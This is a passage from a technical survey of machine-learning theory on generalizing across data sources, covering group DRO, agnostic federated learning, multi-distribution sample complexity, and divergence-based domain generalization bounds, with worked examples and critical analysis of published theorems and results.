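$$R_{D_i}(h)\le\frac{R_{\text{pool}}(h)}{w_i}.$$

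A model that errs on 1% of the pooled reviews may thus err on 50% of the reviews from a source with a 2% share, if all its errors fall on that source. For a target that mixes the sources with weights $\lambda$, the risk is at most $\max_i\lambda_i/w_i$ times the pooled risk. If the small source makes up 20% of the new feed instead of 2%, the factor is 10 and the error rate can reach 10%.

The sources' shares of the training data often have little to do with how people will use the model. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) consider federated learning, which trains one model on data that remains on many phones or other devices. Whether a phone takes part depends on factors such as whether it is charging and online. The authors see no reason to expect the sources to appear in the same proportions when the model is in use, so they propose training it for every mixture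 of the sources.

### From the worst source to the worst mixture

By the mixture identity, a hypothesis's worst risk over all mixtures is its worst source risk, so

$$\min_h\max_\lambda R_{D_\lambda}(h)=\min_h\max_iR_{D_i}(h),$$

and the same hypothesis attains both minima. A learner who minimizes the worst source risk has therefore minimized the worst risk over the convex hull.

That minimum depends on the hypothesis class. In the running example, if the class contains only constant outputs $w$ between 0 and 1 and $D_1$ supplies 98% of the data, pooled training chooses $w=1$, which has a pooled risk of 0.116 but a risk of 0.9 on $D_2$. Worst-source training chooses $w=1/2$, which has a risk of 0.5 on both sources, so the worst risk is lower but the pooled risk rises to 0.5. A class that also contains the error-free rule, "1 at $a$, 0 at $b$", avoids this trade-off. More generally, if the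 class contains the distribution-weighted combinations of good source models, the theorem of Mansour and colleagues ensures that the minimum is low.

### The training game

The maximum over sources makes the objective awkward to minimize directly, because the worst source can change with every small change to the model. Both Mohri and colleagues and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a model to lower $\sum_iq_iR_{D_i}(h)$, and an opponent chooses the weights $q_i$ to raise it. Mohri and colleagues call the approach agnostic federated learning. Sagawa and colleagues call theirs group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, where the groups play the role of the sources. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

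1. Pick a source at random and draw a labelled example from it.
2. Compute the current model's loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the source's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the source's new weight.

If two sources have equal weights and losses of 0.9 and 0.1, one update of both weights with $\eta=1$ changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. An earlier algorithm switched to whichever source had the highest loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the average of the parameters over $T$ steps has a worst-source risk within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the lowest possible. The loss is not convex for neural networks, so for them the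 method has only experimental support.

Training once with fixed weights may not find the worst-source solution. In the convex case, there are always weights for which this solution is *a* minimizer of the weighted loss, but finding them is as hard as solving the game, and other minimizers may be poor. In the running example with constant outputs, the right weights are equal, but then every $w$ has the same weighted risk of 0.5, including $w=1$, which does badly on $D_2$. For non-convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues give an example in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6 but every choice of fixed weights leads to a loss of 1.

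### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the label. In *Waterbirds*, most photographs of waterbirds show water in the background, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In *CelebA*, the model classifies hair as blond or dark, and blond men are rare. In *MultiNLI*, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Each combination of label and feature forms a group. The table gives the test accuracy on the worst group.

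| Training | Method | *Waterbirds* | *CelebA* | *MultiNLI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Stopped early | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the smallest group, so the worst training loss was already close to zero and no mixture of the groups could raise it much. The failures appeared only on new examples. A strong penalty on large parameters, or stopping early, prevents a perfect fit. ERM then keeps a high average accuracy but does poorly on the rare groups, while group DRO does better on them.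 With early stopping, protecting the rare groups lowered group DRO's average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

Even then, small groups overfit more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on *Waterbirds* from 84.6% to 90.5%. They also compared group DRO with sampling all groups equally often, tuning both methods. Equal sampling came fairly close on the image tasks (88.0% against group DRO's 91.4%, and 83.3% against 88.9%), but on *MultiNLI* it reached 64.8%, against 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ERM.

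Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, later proved why regularization matters so much. When a linear model with more parameters than training examples is trained by gradient descent on the squared loss, every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Reweighting changes the coefficients, but the total change is still a linear combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label, so any weighting scheme that brings the training loss to zero ends at the same model as ERM. They extend the result to very wide neural networks and show that regularization can help only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

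Recent experiments with group DRO have given mixed results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that it generally corrected such failures better than retraining only a network's last layer, though it took longer to converge. In one artificial test, the correction fixed about half of the misclassified minority examples but somewhat reduced accuracy on the majority groups. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, trained four Llama language models to classify statements in messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models by an average of 1.9 points on the main categories. They attribute this to noisy weight updates when a batch contains few examples of a group, and to the fact that raising one group's weight necessarily lowers the others'. Their own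 version tracks a running average of each group's loss and never lowers a weight below the normal level, and it improved all four models. The training set had only 448 messages, so these results are weak evidence about group DRO in general.

### How many labelled examples it takes

Sampling error also depends on the worst source. Mohri and colleagues bound the difference between training risk and true risk on a mixture $D_\lambda$. With $m$ examples in total, the part of their bound that reflects chance in the sample is proportional to

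$$\sqrt{\frac sm},\qquad s=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{w_i}.$$

If $\lambda$ matches the data shares, $s=1$ and all $m$ examples count in full. If the target is source $i$ alone, $s=1/w_i$ and only the $mw_i$ examples from that source count. A guarantee for every mixture is therefore limited by the size of the smallest source. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that this makes the bound loose for phones, which typically supply a few hundred examples each. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) finds the same limit when a learner uses validation data to choose the settings for group DRO.

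A learner who can decide where to collect the next example does much better. *Multi-distribution learning* is the study of how many labelled examples such a learner needs to find a hypothesis whose worst source risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achieved by any hypothesis in the class. This $\varepsilon$ is different from the $\epsilon$ that bounded the source models' risks. The number of examples depends on the number of sources $k$ and on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that label points 1 above some threshold on a line have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0.

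Learning one source takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so learning $k$ sources separately takes $dk/\varepsilon^2$. In December 2023, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that order

$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for all the sources together, up to logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound that Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao had proved in 2022. For $d=1000$, $k=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, and without constants and logarithms, the new bound gives $1050\times400=420{,}000$ examples, against 20 million for learning the sources separately. A single source would already take 400,000, so the other 49 add only 5%.

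The reduction in examples comes from separating fitting from testing. The learner fits a hypothesis to examples from the current mixture, tests it on each source, raises the weights of the sources where it does badly, and repeats. Fitting takes many examples because the learner has to choose among all the hypotheses in the class, but testing one fixed hypothesis takes only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples per source, however large $d$ is. The game lasts for about $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so drawing fresh data for every fit brings the total to order $d/\varepsilon^4$, the bound of Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*. In the example, that is 160 million, eight times as many as learning the sources separately would take. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by reusing examples from earlier rounds. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently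 proved almost the same bound as theirs with a different method, which keeps the source losses within a narrow range so that fewer rounds suffice.

If the learner has to fix the number of examples from each source in advance, the saving disappears. Awasthi and colleagues note that the learner then needs at least on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples. A company that already has its dataset and cannot add to it therefore cannot rely on the lower bound of 420,000.

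### Why the predictor is random or a vote

The game guarantees a low worst-source risk for the *average* of the hypotheses from all rounds, not for any one of them. Suppose the class in the running example contains only $h_1$ and $h_2$. Each has a risk of 0.9 on one of the sources, but a predictor that picks one of them at random for each input has an expected risk of 0.5 on both. The algorithm outputs a randomized predictor of this kind.

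Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any algorithm that returns a single hypothesis from the class needs at least order $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples on some problem, so it loses the entire reduction in sample size that a random predictor allows. For the company, a random predictor means that two identical reviews can receive different ratings.

A majority vote among the hypotheses is deterministic, but it is *improper*, meaning that it usually lies outside the class. As with rounding, its error rate is at most twice that of the random choice. The factor of two matters little if some hypothesis in the class is perfect on every source, because the learner can compensate with a smaller $\varepsilon$. But if the best achievable worst-source error is 10%, the bound on the vote's error is slightly over 20%.

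### Fewer rounds, more examples

Each round of adaptive sampling means going back to the annotators, which is slow. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, ask how much of the reduction in samples remains if the learner has only $r$ rounds.

Their lower bound relies on sources of very different difficulty, where examples from one do not help the learner with another. Suppose there are 100 sources. One needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each and the other 89 need 10 each, but the learner does not know which is which. With three rounds, it can draw 10 examples from every source, then 100 from each of the 11 it has not yet learned, and finally 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, it has to skip one of the first two steps. It can draw 100 from every source and then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 11,000, or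 10 from every source and then 1,000 from each of the remaining 11, for 12,000. With one round, it has to draw 1,000 from every source, for a total of 100,000.

When some hypothesis is perfect on every source, Haghtalab and colleagues show that $r$ rounds require about $dk^{c/r}/\varepsilon$ examples, with $c$ between 1 and 2. About $\log k$ rounds achieve the lowest possible order, $(d+k)/\varepsilon$, but three rounds are enough to reduce the number of examples to order $(d\sqrt k+k)/\varepsilon$. With the same numbers as before, that is 1 million examples for one round, about 142,000 for three and 21,000 for about $\log k$.

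If no hypothesis is perfect, their algorithm needs about $\sqrt k$ rounds to reach the optimal sample complexity, which is of order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. Earlier algorithms with that sample complexity needed a number of rounds that grew rapidly as $\varepsilon$ shrank. It is not known whether far fewer than $\sqrt k$ rounds are enough. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the number of rounds must grow as a power of $k$, but only for an abstract optimization problem that covers most existing methods, so the limit might not apply to a new kind of algorithm.

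### One noisy source

Worst-source training concentrates on the source with the highest loss, whether the model has neglected that source or its labels are unpredictable. An example that Mohri and colleagues use in favour of the method also shows this weakness. Two sources always produce the same input. Its label is always 1 in the reliable source, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the noisy one. The model outputs a probability $p$ for the label 1, so its cross-entropy is $-\log p$ on the reliable source and $-\frac12\log p-\frac12\log(1-p)$ on the noisy one. No model can get below $\log2\approx0.693$ on the noisy source, so the model's regret there is its loss minus $\log2$. On the reliable source, its regret equals its loss.

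| What training minimizes | $p$ | Loss, reliable source | Loss, noisy source | Regret, reliable source | Regret, noisy source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled risk, equal shares | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.288 | 0.144 |
| Worst source risk | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Worst regret | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Worst mixture with at most 60% noisy data | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.780 | 0.357 | 0.087 |

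Mohri and colleagues point out that worst-source training lowers the highest loss from 0.837 to 0.693. But the model then learns nothing from the reliable source, and its predictions there also become no better than chance. The effect is the same with more sources, because the opponent can keep its weight on one badly annotated source throughout training.

Minimizing the worst regret removes the advantage that noise gives a source, because regret subtracts the loss that no model can avoid. In the example, it leads to a *more* confident prediction than pooling. The guarantee still extends to every mixture, by the argument that Freni and colleagues used for the squared error. However, the learner has to know the lowest achievable risk on each source. The obvious way to estimate it is to train a separate model on each source, which again requires $dk/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

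### Narrower sets of mixtures

Another remedy is to exclude mixtures that nobody expects, such as a target that consists entirely of noisy data. Mohri and colleagues allow the worst case to be taken over any chosen set of mixtures. If the noisy source makes up at most a share $c$ of the target, the best prediction is $p=1-c/2$, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as $c$ falls from 1. The last row of the table uses $c=0.6$. The loss is then at most 0.611 on mixtures within that limit, but it can reach 0.780 on mixtures outside it.

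A limit also reduces sampling error. With 50 sources of equal size, a guarantee for every mixture has to allow for $s=50$. If no source may exceed 10% of the target, $s$ is at most 5, so the effective sample size is ten times as large. Mohri and colleagues discourage large $s$ during training by subtracting a multiple of $\sum_i(\lambda_i-w_i)^2/w_i$, which equals $s-1$, from the opponent's objective. The opponent then gains from moving away from the data shares only if doing so raises the loss by more than the penalty.

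Quantile risk minimization, which *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews, minimizes a chosen quantile of the risks on the training domains instead of the largest risk. The aim is a model that does well on a new domain with the corresponding probability, for example 90%. With ten training domains, the method can largely ignore the worst one. This is reasonable if that domain is merely noisy, but not if it represents people who will use the model.

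Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, change what the opponent mixes. It mixes only the sources' label probabilities, so that the target follows

$$q_T(y\mid x)=\sum_i\beta_i\,q_i(y\mid x),$$

with weights $\beta$ that must remain close to a reference value, such as equal weights. The inputs come from an unlabelled sample of the target, and the opponent may shift each of them slightly. The target's inputs can therefore lie far outside the hull of the sources' input distributions. On the other hand, $\beta$ is the same for every input, whereas in a true mixture the weights lean towards whichever source produces that input more often. A mixture of book and hotel reviews may thus fall outside the set if the two sources label some texts differently.

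Kim and colleagues report better results than established methods on digit recognition, *Waterbirds* and *CelebA*, especially with very little target data. But their method requires some target inputs, which makes it domain adaptation. The company has never seen any travel reviews, so it would have to guess the inputs as well as $\beta$.

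## Bounds that use the distance to the convex hull

Worst-source training covers every mixture of book and kitchen reviews, but travel reviews are not such a mixture. The density-ratio bound also applies to targets that are not mixtures, but it becomes infinite if the target contains even one phrase absent from the sources. Albuquerque and colleagues use a distance of at most 2 and add it to the source risk instead of multiplying the risk by it.

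### Telling two domains apart

Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of classifiers $\eta$ that answer 0 or 1 for each input. The H-divergence between two domains is

$$d_{\mathcal H}(D,D')=2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal H}\big|P_D(\eta=1)-P_{D'}(\eta=1)\big|.$$

The divergence is 0 if every classifier in the class outputs 1 equally often on both domains, and 2 if some classifier outputs 1 on all of one domain and none of the other. In the running example, the classifier that outputs 1 only at $a$ does so with probability 0.9 on $D_1$ and 0.1 on $D_2$. No classifier has a larger difference than this 0.8, so the divergence is $2\times0.8=1.6$.

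A learner can estimate the divergence without labels, by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. Take equally many inputs from both and let $\eta$ answer 1 for $D$ and 0 for $D'$. Its error rate is

$$e(\eta)=\tfrac12\big(1-P_D(\eta=1)\big)+\tfrac12P_{D'}(\eta=1)=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\big(P_D(\eta=1)-P_{D'}(\eta=1)\big).$$

Therefore, if the class contains the reverse of each of its classifiers, $d_{\mathcal H}=2(1-2e^*)$, where $e^*$ is the lowest error rate in the class. In the running example $e^*=0.1$, so $d_{\mathcal H}$ is again 1.6. A poorly trained classifier has an error rate above $e^*$, so using its error rate in the formula makes the domains look closer than they are.

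### The bound and its four terms

Let $U$ be the unseen target and $D_\pi$ the mixture of the sources nearest to it, with weights $\pi_i$. For hypotheses with outputs between 0 and 1 and the absolute loss, the theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues is

$$R_U(h)\le\sum_i\pi_iR_{D_i}(h)+\gamma+\epsilon+\Delta.$$

The first term is the risk of $h$ on the sources, weighted as in the nearest mixture. The second, $\gamma$, is the H-divergence between the target and that mixture. The third, $\epsilon$, is the largest H-divergence between any two sources (not the earlier $\epsilon$, which bounded the risks of the source models). The last, $\Delta$, measures how much the target's labelling rule differs from the average rule $f_\pi=\sum_i\pi_if_i$, and is zero when all domains share a labelling rule.

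Both divergences use a class of classifiers, each defined by two hypotheses $h$ and $h'$ and a threshold $t$. The classifier outputs 1 wherever the hypotheses' outputs differ by more than $t$. A difference between domains therefore affects the divergences only if it changes how often two hypotheses differ by more than some threshold.

When the sources label the same input differently, $\Delta$ can be positive even if the target is an exact mixture of them. Suppose $D_1$ labels $a$ as 1 and $D_2$ labels it as 0. In the equal mixture, nine out of ten occurrences of $a$ come from $D_1$, so the label is 1 with probability 0.9. But $f_\pi(a)$ is 0.5, because $f_\pi$ weights the two sources' labeling rules equally at every input.

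### Why two mixtures are never further apart than two sources

The proof uses a lemma that limits the divergence between any two mixtures of the sources to $\epsilon$. For a classifier $\eta$, let $p_i$ be the probability that it outputs 1 on source $i$. On a mixture, this probability is a weighted average of the $p_i$, so it lies between the smallest and the largest $p_i$. It can therefore differ between two mixtures by at most $\max_ip_i-\min_ip_i$. This is the difference between two of the sources, so it is at most $\epsilon/2$. This holds for every $\eta$, so the divergence between the mixtures is at most $\epsilon$.

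The rest of the proof compares the target with the nearest mixture. Assume a common labelling rule $f$. The loss $|h(x)-f(x)|$ lies between 0 and 1, and the mean of such a quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds $t$. So

$$R_U(h)-R_{D_\pi}(h)=\int_0^1\Big[P_U\big(|h-f|>t\big)-P_{D_\pi}\big(|h-f|>t\big)\Big]dt\le\frac\gamma2.$$

The inequality holds because "$|h-f|>t$" is one of the classifiers in the special class, provided that $f$ itself is among the hypotheses. By the mixture identity, $R_{D_\pi}(h)=\sum_i\pi_iR_{D_i}(h)$, and so

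$$R_U(h)\le\sum_i\pi_iR_{D_i}(h)+\frac\gamma2.$$

This bound does not contain $\epsilon$. The first inequality in Albuquerque and colleagues' proof, which has $\gamma$ in place of $\gamma/2$ and includes the labelling term, does not contain it either. They then replace the distance from the target to the mixture with the average of the target's distances to the separate sources. Each of these distances can be as large as $\gamma+\epsilon$, which introduces $\epsilon$ into the theorem.

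The theorem omits the condition on $f$ and is false without it. Let the class contain only constant hypotheses and let the target produce only $a$. Two constants differ by the same amount at every input, so the distance the class defines between any two domains is 0, and $\gamma=\epsilon=0$. The theorem then bounds the target risk of $h_2$, which always outputs 0, by its highest source risk, 0.9, but its target risk is 1. The older single-source bound of Ben-David and colleagues avoids this problem by adding the lowest total risk that a single hypothesis in the class can have on both domains.

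### Testing the bound inside the hull

When the target is a mixture of the sources and all domains share a labelling rule, $\gamma$ and $\Delta$ are zero. Albuquerque and colleagues state as a corollary that the target risk is then at most $\sum_i\pi_iR_{D_i}(h)+\epsilon$. But the risk on a mixture equals the first term exactly, so $\epsilon$ only makes the bound looser.

The table compares the two bounds in the running example for the hypothesis that outputs 1 at $a$ and 0 at $b$ and $c$. It assumes that the true label of $c$ is 1 and that the hypothesis class contains every rule whose outputs are 0 or 1.

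| Target | $\gamma$ | Bound without $\epsilon$ | Theorem, with $\epsilon=1.6$ | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ equally often | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| $a$ only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 99% $a$ and $b$ equally often, 1% $c$ | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.01 |
| $c$ only | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 1 |

A risk can never exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information about any of these targets. The same can happen in other examples, because $\epsilon=2(1-2e^*)$ exceeds 1 whenever a classifier in the special class can tell two sources apart with more than 75% accuracy. Such a classifier could probably tell book reviews from kitchen reviews with much higher accuracy than that.

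Without $\epsilon$, the bound is exact in three of the four rows. It is also finite for the target with 1% of $c$, where the density-ratio bound is infinite. But it is loose when the target is a selection from a source. The knife shop's reviews make up half of all kitchen reviews, so the density-ratio bound on its error rate is 8%. If the class can single out reviews about knives, their distance from kitchen reviews is 1, and adding half of that to the kitchen model's 4% gives a bound of 54%.

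### Whether $\epsilon$ is the price of not knowing the mixture

The best defence of $\epsilon$ is that the learner doesn't know the weights $\pi_i$. Training uses some fixed weights $w_i$, such as the sources' shares of the data, and the learner observes the pooled risk $R_{\text{pool}}(h)=\sum_iw_iR_{D_i}(h)$. By the lemma, the training mixture is at most $\epsilon$ away from any other mixture. Under the same conditions as before, every mixture $D_\lambda$ therefore satisfies

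$$R_{D_\lambda}(h)\le R_{\text{pool}}(h)+\frac\epsilon2.$$

The learner can estimate every term on the right-hand side from source data, unlike in the theorem itself, which weights the risks by the unknown $\pi_i$.

However, the worst source risk also bounds the risk on every mixture, and this bound is at least as tight. Each source is itself a mixture, so the inequality also applies to the worst source and gives $\max_iR_{D_i}(h)\le R_{\text{pool}}(h)+\epsilon/2$. For the model that errs on 8% of book reviews and 12% of kitchen reviews, the worst source risk gives a bound of 12%. If a domain classifier can tell the two kinds of review apart 95% of the time, $\epsilon/2$ is 0.9. With equal shares, the pooled risk is 10%, so the other bound is $10\%+90\%=100\%$.

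The divergence is more useful when one of the sources has no labels. If the company also has a large collection of unlabelled toy reviews, it cannot compute the risk on them, but it can bound that risk by estimating their distance from the labelled reviews.

The $\epsilon$ term also complicates the advice that Albuquerque and colleagues draw from their theorem, which is to collect diverse sources. Adding a source enlarges the hull, so $\gamma$ can only fall. But the new source can never lower $\epsilon$, and if it is very different from the others, it may raise $\epsilon$ by more than $\gamma$ falls, a conflict that does not arise in the bound without $\epsilon$.

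### An encoder that hides the source

Albuquerque and colleagues use the theorem to design a training method, which they call G2DM. The learner cannot measure $\gamma$, but it can lower the source risks and $\epsilon$. G2DM does both by passing every input through an *encoder*, a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers. A task classifier predicts the label from those numbers, while one *discriminator* per source tries to recognize that source's inputs. Training repeats four steps:

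1. Draw a batch of labelled examples from every source and encode them.
2. Adjust each discriminator so that it recognizes its own source better.
3. Adjust the task classifier so that it predicts the labels better.
4. Adjust the encoder so that the task classifier does better and the discriminators do worse. In the reported image experiments, the task had a weight of 0.8 and the discriminators 0.2.

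With ten sources, this method needs ten discriminators, whereas comparing every pair would need 45. Each discriminator measures the distance from one source to the mixture of all the others. That distance can be zero for a source that lies halfway between two others, but if it is zero for every source, all the sources are identical.

This kind of training is unstable. Albuquerque and colleagues put a fixed random projection in front of each discriminator to make its task harder. In one test, with sketches as the unseen domain, training did not converge without the projections. In a later test with a different network, the best settings they found did not include them.

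### The reported results

The image experiments used two collections, each with four domains. *VLCS* combines photographs of five kinds of object from four datasets, and *PACS* shows seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In each run, Albuquerque and colleagues withheld one domain and trained on the other three. In a third experiment, they used electrical brain signals to predict whether a person's mood was positive, neutral or negative. Each of the 15 subjects was a domain, and for each withheld subject they trained on ten others and used the remaining four for validation.

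| Task | Data used to select the model | ERM | G2DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLCS* | withheld domain | 74.9% | 75.9% |
| *PACS* | withheld domain | 71.6% | 73.6% |
| Mood | withheld subject | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Mood | source subjects only | 52.0% | 55.8% |

G2DM does better on average, but its gains on images are uneven. On *VLCS*, accuracy rose by 7 points on LabelMe and fell by more than 2 on two other datasets. On *PACS*, it rose by 5 points on sketches and fell by 2 on photographs.

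More importantly, the first three rows of the table do not reflect the problem that the theorem addresses, because Albuquerque and colleagues used the withheld domain to decide which version of the model to keep. They call this an optimistic scenario. When they selected the *PACS* model by its accuracy on the source domains instead, G2DM's average fell from 73.5% to 65.6%, and its accuracy on sketches from 65% to 49%. They give no matching figure for ERM on *PACS*, so the last row is the only fair comparison with ERM. With a deeper network, the choice of selection data mattered less, and G2DM selected by source accuracy averaged 81.1% on *PACS*, against 79.2% for a competing method called JiGen.

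They also removed one of the three *VLCS* sources at a time, which lowered the accuracy in most cases. The largest drop came from removing the VOC photographs when the unseen domain was Caltech-101. G2DM fell from 95.5% to 81.8% and ERM from 97.9% to 84.7%. This fits the idea that $\gamma$ grows when the hull shrinks. But ERM, which does not hide where the inputs came from, lost about as much as G2DM, so the benefit of the extra source does not depend on hiding it.

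### What the encoder can do to the other terms

Hiding the source can remove the information that determines the label. In the running example, the sources differ only in how often they produce $a$ and $b$. An encoder that makes the sources indistinguishable has to give $a$ and $b$ the same code, so the task classifier can only output a constant and has a risk of at least 0.5 on one of the sources. The sources also no longer share a labelling rule, because the code has label 1 with probability 0.9 in $D_1$ and 0.1 in $D_2$. The encoder has reduced $\epsilon$ from 1.6 to 0 but introduced a difference of 0.8 between the sources' probabilities of label 1 given the code.

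The same problem arises whenever label frequencies differ between sources. If the encoded sources are identical, a classifier that outputs 0 or 1 predicts 1 with the same probability $p$ on each. If the true frequencies of the label 1 are $r_1$ and $r_2$, its error rates are at least $|r_1-p|$ and $|r_2-p|$, which sum to at least $|r_1-r_2|$. This error is at least visible in training as a higher source risk, so training can produce an encoder that doesn't match the sources perfectly.

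The encoder's effect on a new input is not visible during training. Suppose the target produces only $c$, and the encoder keeps $a$ and $b$ apart. If the encoder gives $c$ its own code, $\gamma$ stays at 2. If it happens to give $c$ the same code as $a$, the target looks like "$a$ only" and $\gamma$ falls to 0.2. But the model then gives $c$ the label of $a$, which is always wrong if the true label of $c$ is 0. The encoder has moved the risk from $\gamma$ to the labelling term without lowering it.

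Albuquerque and colleagues acknowledge that their method, G2DM, cannot directly reduce $\gamma$. On *PACS*, they trained classifiers on the encoded images to estimate the distances between domains. Compared with ERM, G2DM brought most pairs of sources closer together, except when photographs were the unseen domain. In most cases it also brought the unseen domain closer to the sources, which is encouraging because $\gamma$ is at most the distance to the nearest source. But they needed images from the unseen domain to check this, and the estimates cover the encoded inputs but not their labels.

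### A bound based on margins

*MADG* (Dayal, Cenkeramaddi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the structure of this bound but replaces the H-divergence. Its models give each label a score, and the *margin* of a prediction is half the difference between the true label's score and the highest score among the other labels. The margin loss is 1 if the margin is negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to a chosen value $\rho$, and is 0 for larger margins.

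Their distance between two domains depends on the model $f$ in training. They take the labels that $f$ predicts, let a second model try to agree with them with a large margin, and compare its margin loss on the two domains. The distance is the largest difference that any second model can produce. This needs a search over one model instead of pairs of models, and it ignores differences between the domains that have nothing to do with the current predictions. The resulting bound is

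$$\text{error of }f\text{ on }U\le\sum_i\pi_i\,\text{loss}_i(f)+\epsilon+\gamma+\bar\lambda,$$

where $\text{loss}_i$ is the margin loss on source $i$, and $\bar\lambda$ is the lowest total of source and target loss that any single model can achieve. The term $\bar\lambda$ plays the same role as the extra term of Ben-David and colleagues, so the labelling rule need not belong to the class.

Both $\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda$ depend on the target and cannot be observed. Dayal and colleagues first bound the error on an unlabelled domain by the loss on labelled ones. Applying that result with the nearest mixture as the single source removes $\epsilon$ here too. Even then, $\bar\lambda$ includes unavoidable errors twice. If the target is a mixture on which the lowest achievable loss is 10%, $\bar\lambda$ is 20% and the bound is at least 30%.

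Dayal and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ on *Colored MNIST*, a set of coloured digits with two labels, using images from the target. The colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of images in two of its domains, but in only 10% in the third. They got small values, between 0.043 and 0.054, and take this as support for their method when the target is inside the hull. But the colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in every mixture of the first two domains, so the third domain is far outside their hull. ERM was right only 28.7% of the time on the third domain, so a small distance between the inputs did not prevent it from failing. Their method reached 50.5%, about as good as guessing.

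On five image collections, with models selected on the withheld domain, they report an average accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 65.0% for ERM. Two older methods based on the H-divergence averaged 63.8% and 64.1%. Almost all of the advantage over ERM comes from one collection, *OfficeHome* (71.3% compared with 66.4%). On the other four, the averages differ by less than 0.1 points.

### Assuming that the target is a mixture

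Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, remove $\gamma$ by assuming that the target is a mixture of the sources. They compare domains by regret instead of risk. The *transfer measure* from one domain to another is the largest amount by which any hypothesis in a chosen set has more regret on the second than on the first. Write $T_{\max}$ for the largest transfer measure between two sources, $R^*$ for the lowest achievable risk on a domain, and $C$ for a central distribution chosen to be close to all the sources. Their bound is

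$$R_U(h)\le R_C(h)+R_U^*-R_C^*+\tfrac12T_{\max}.$$

The learner can't observe $R_U^*$, the lowest achievable risk on the target, or $C$. The proof also assumes that a distribution halfway between two sources exists. In the running example, with all hypotheses allowed, $T_{\max}$ is 0.8 and the bound for the error-free rule is 0.4, which is tighter than 1.6 but looser than the 0 given by the mixture identity.

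The transfer measure is more useful for explaining training methods than for bounding the risk of a finished model. If one set of parameters is optimal on every source, all the gradients are zero there, so a small change in the parameters can affect the losses on two sources differently only through their second and higher derivatives. Chen and colleagues use this to bound the transfer measure by the differences between those derivatives, assuming the loss is strongly convex in the last layer's parameters. If no parameters are optimal on every source, differences in the gradients and in the achievable losses also matter. They conclude that training should match both first and second derivatives across sources, whereas many earlier methods matched only one.

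Chen and colleagues' algorithm does this with exact formulas for the last layer. On five image collections, with models again selected on the withheld domain, it averaged 71.5% accuracy, against 69.2% for ERM and 71.2% for Fishr, an existing method that matches derivatives approximately. About two thirds of the gain over ERM came from *Colored MNIST*. Chen and colleagues say they aim only to show that their theory covers existing algorithms, not to beat them.

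Chen and colleagues defend the assumption that the target is a mixture by noting that a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. This is true if one can choose the Gaussians to suit the target, but in domain generalization the components are the sources, which are already fixed. No mixture of book and kitchen reviews approximates travel reviews, however many of each the company collects. Chen and colleagues list among their limitations that the assumption may not hold and may be impossible to verify.

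### Measuring how far the probability has to move

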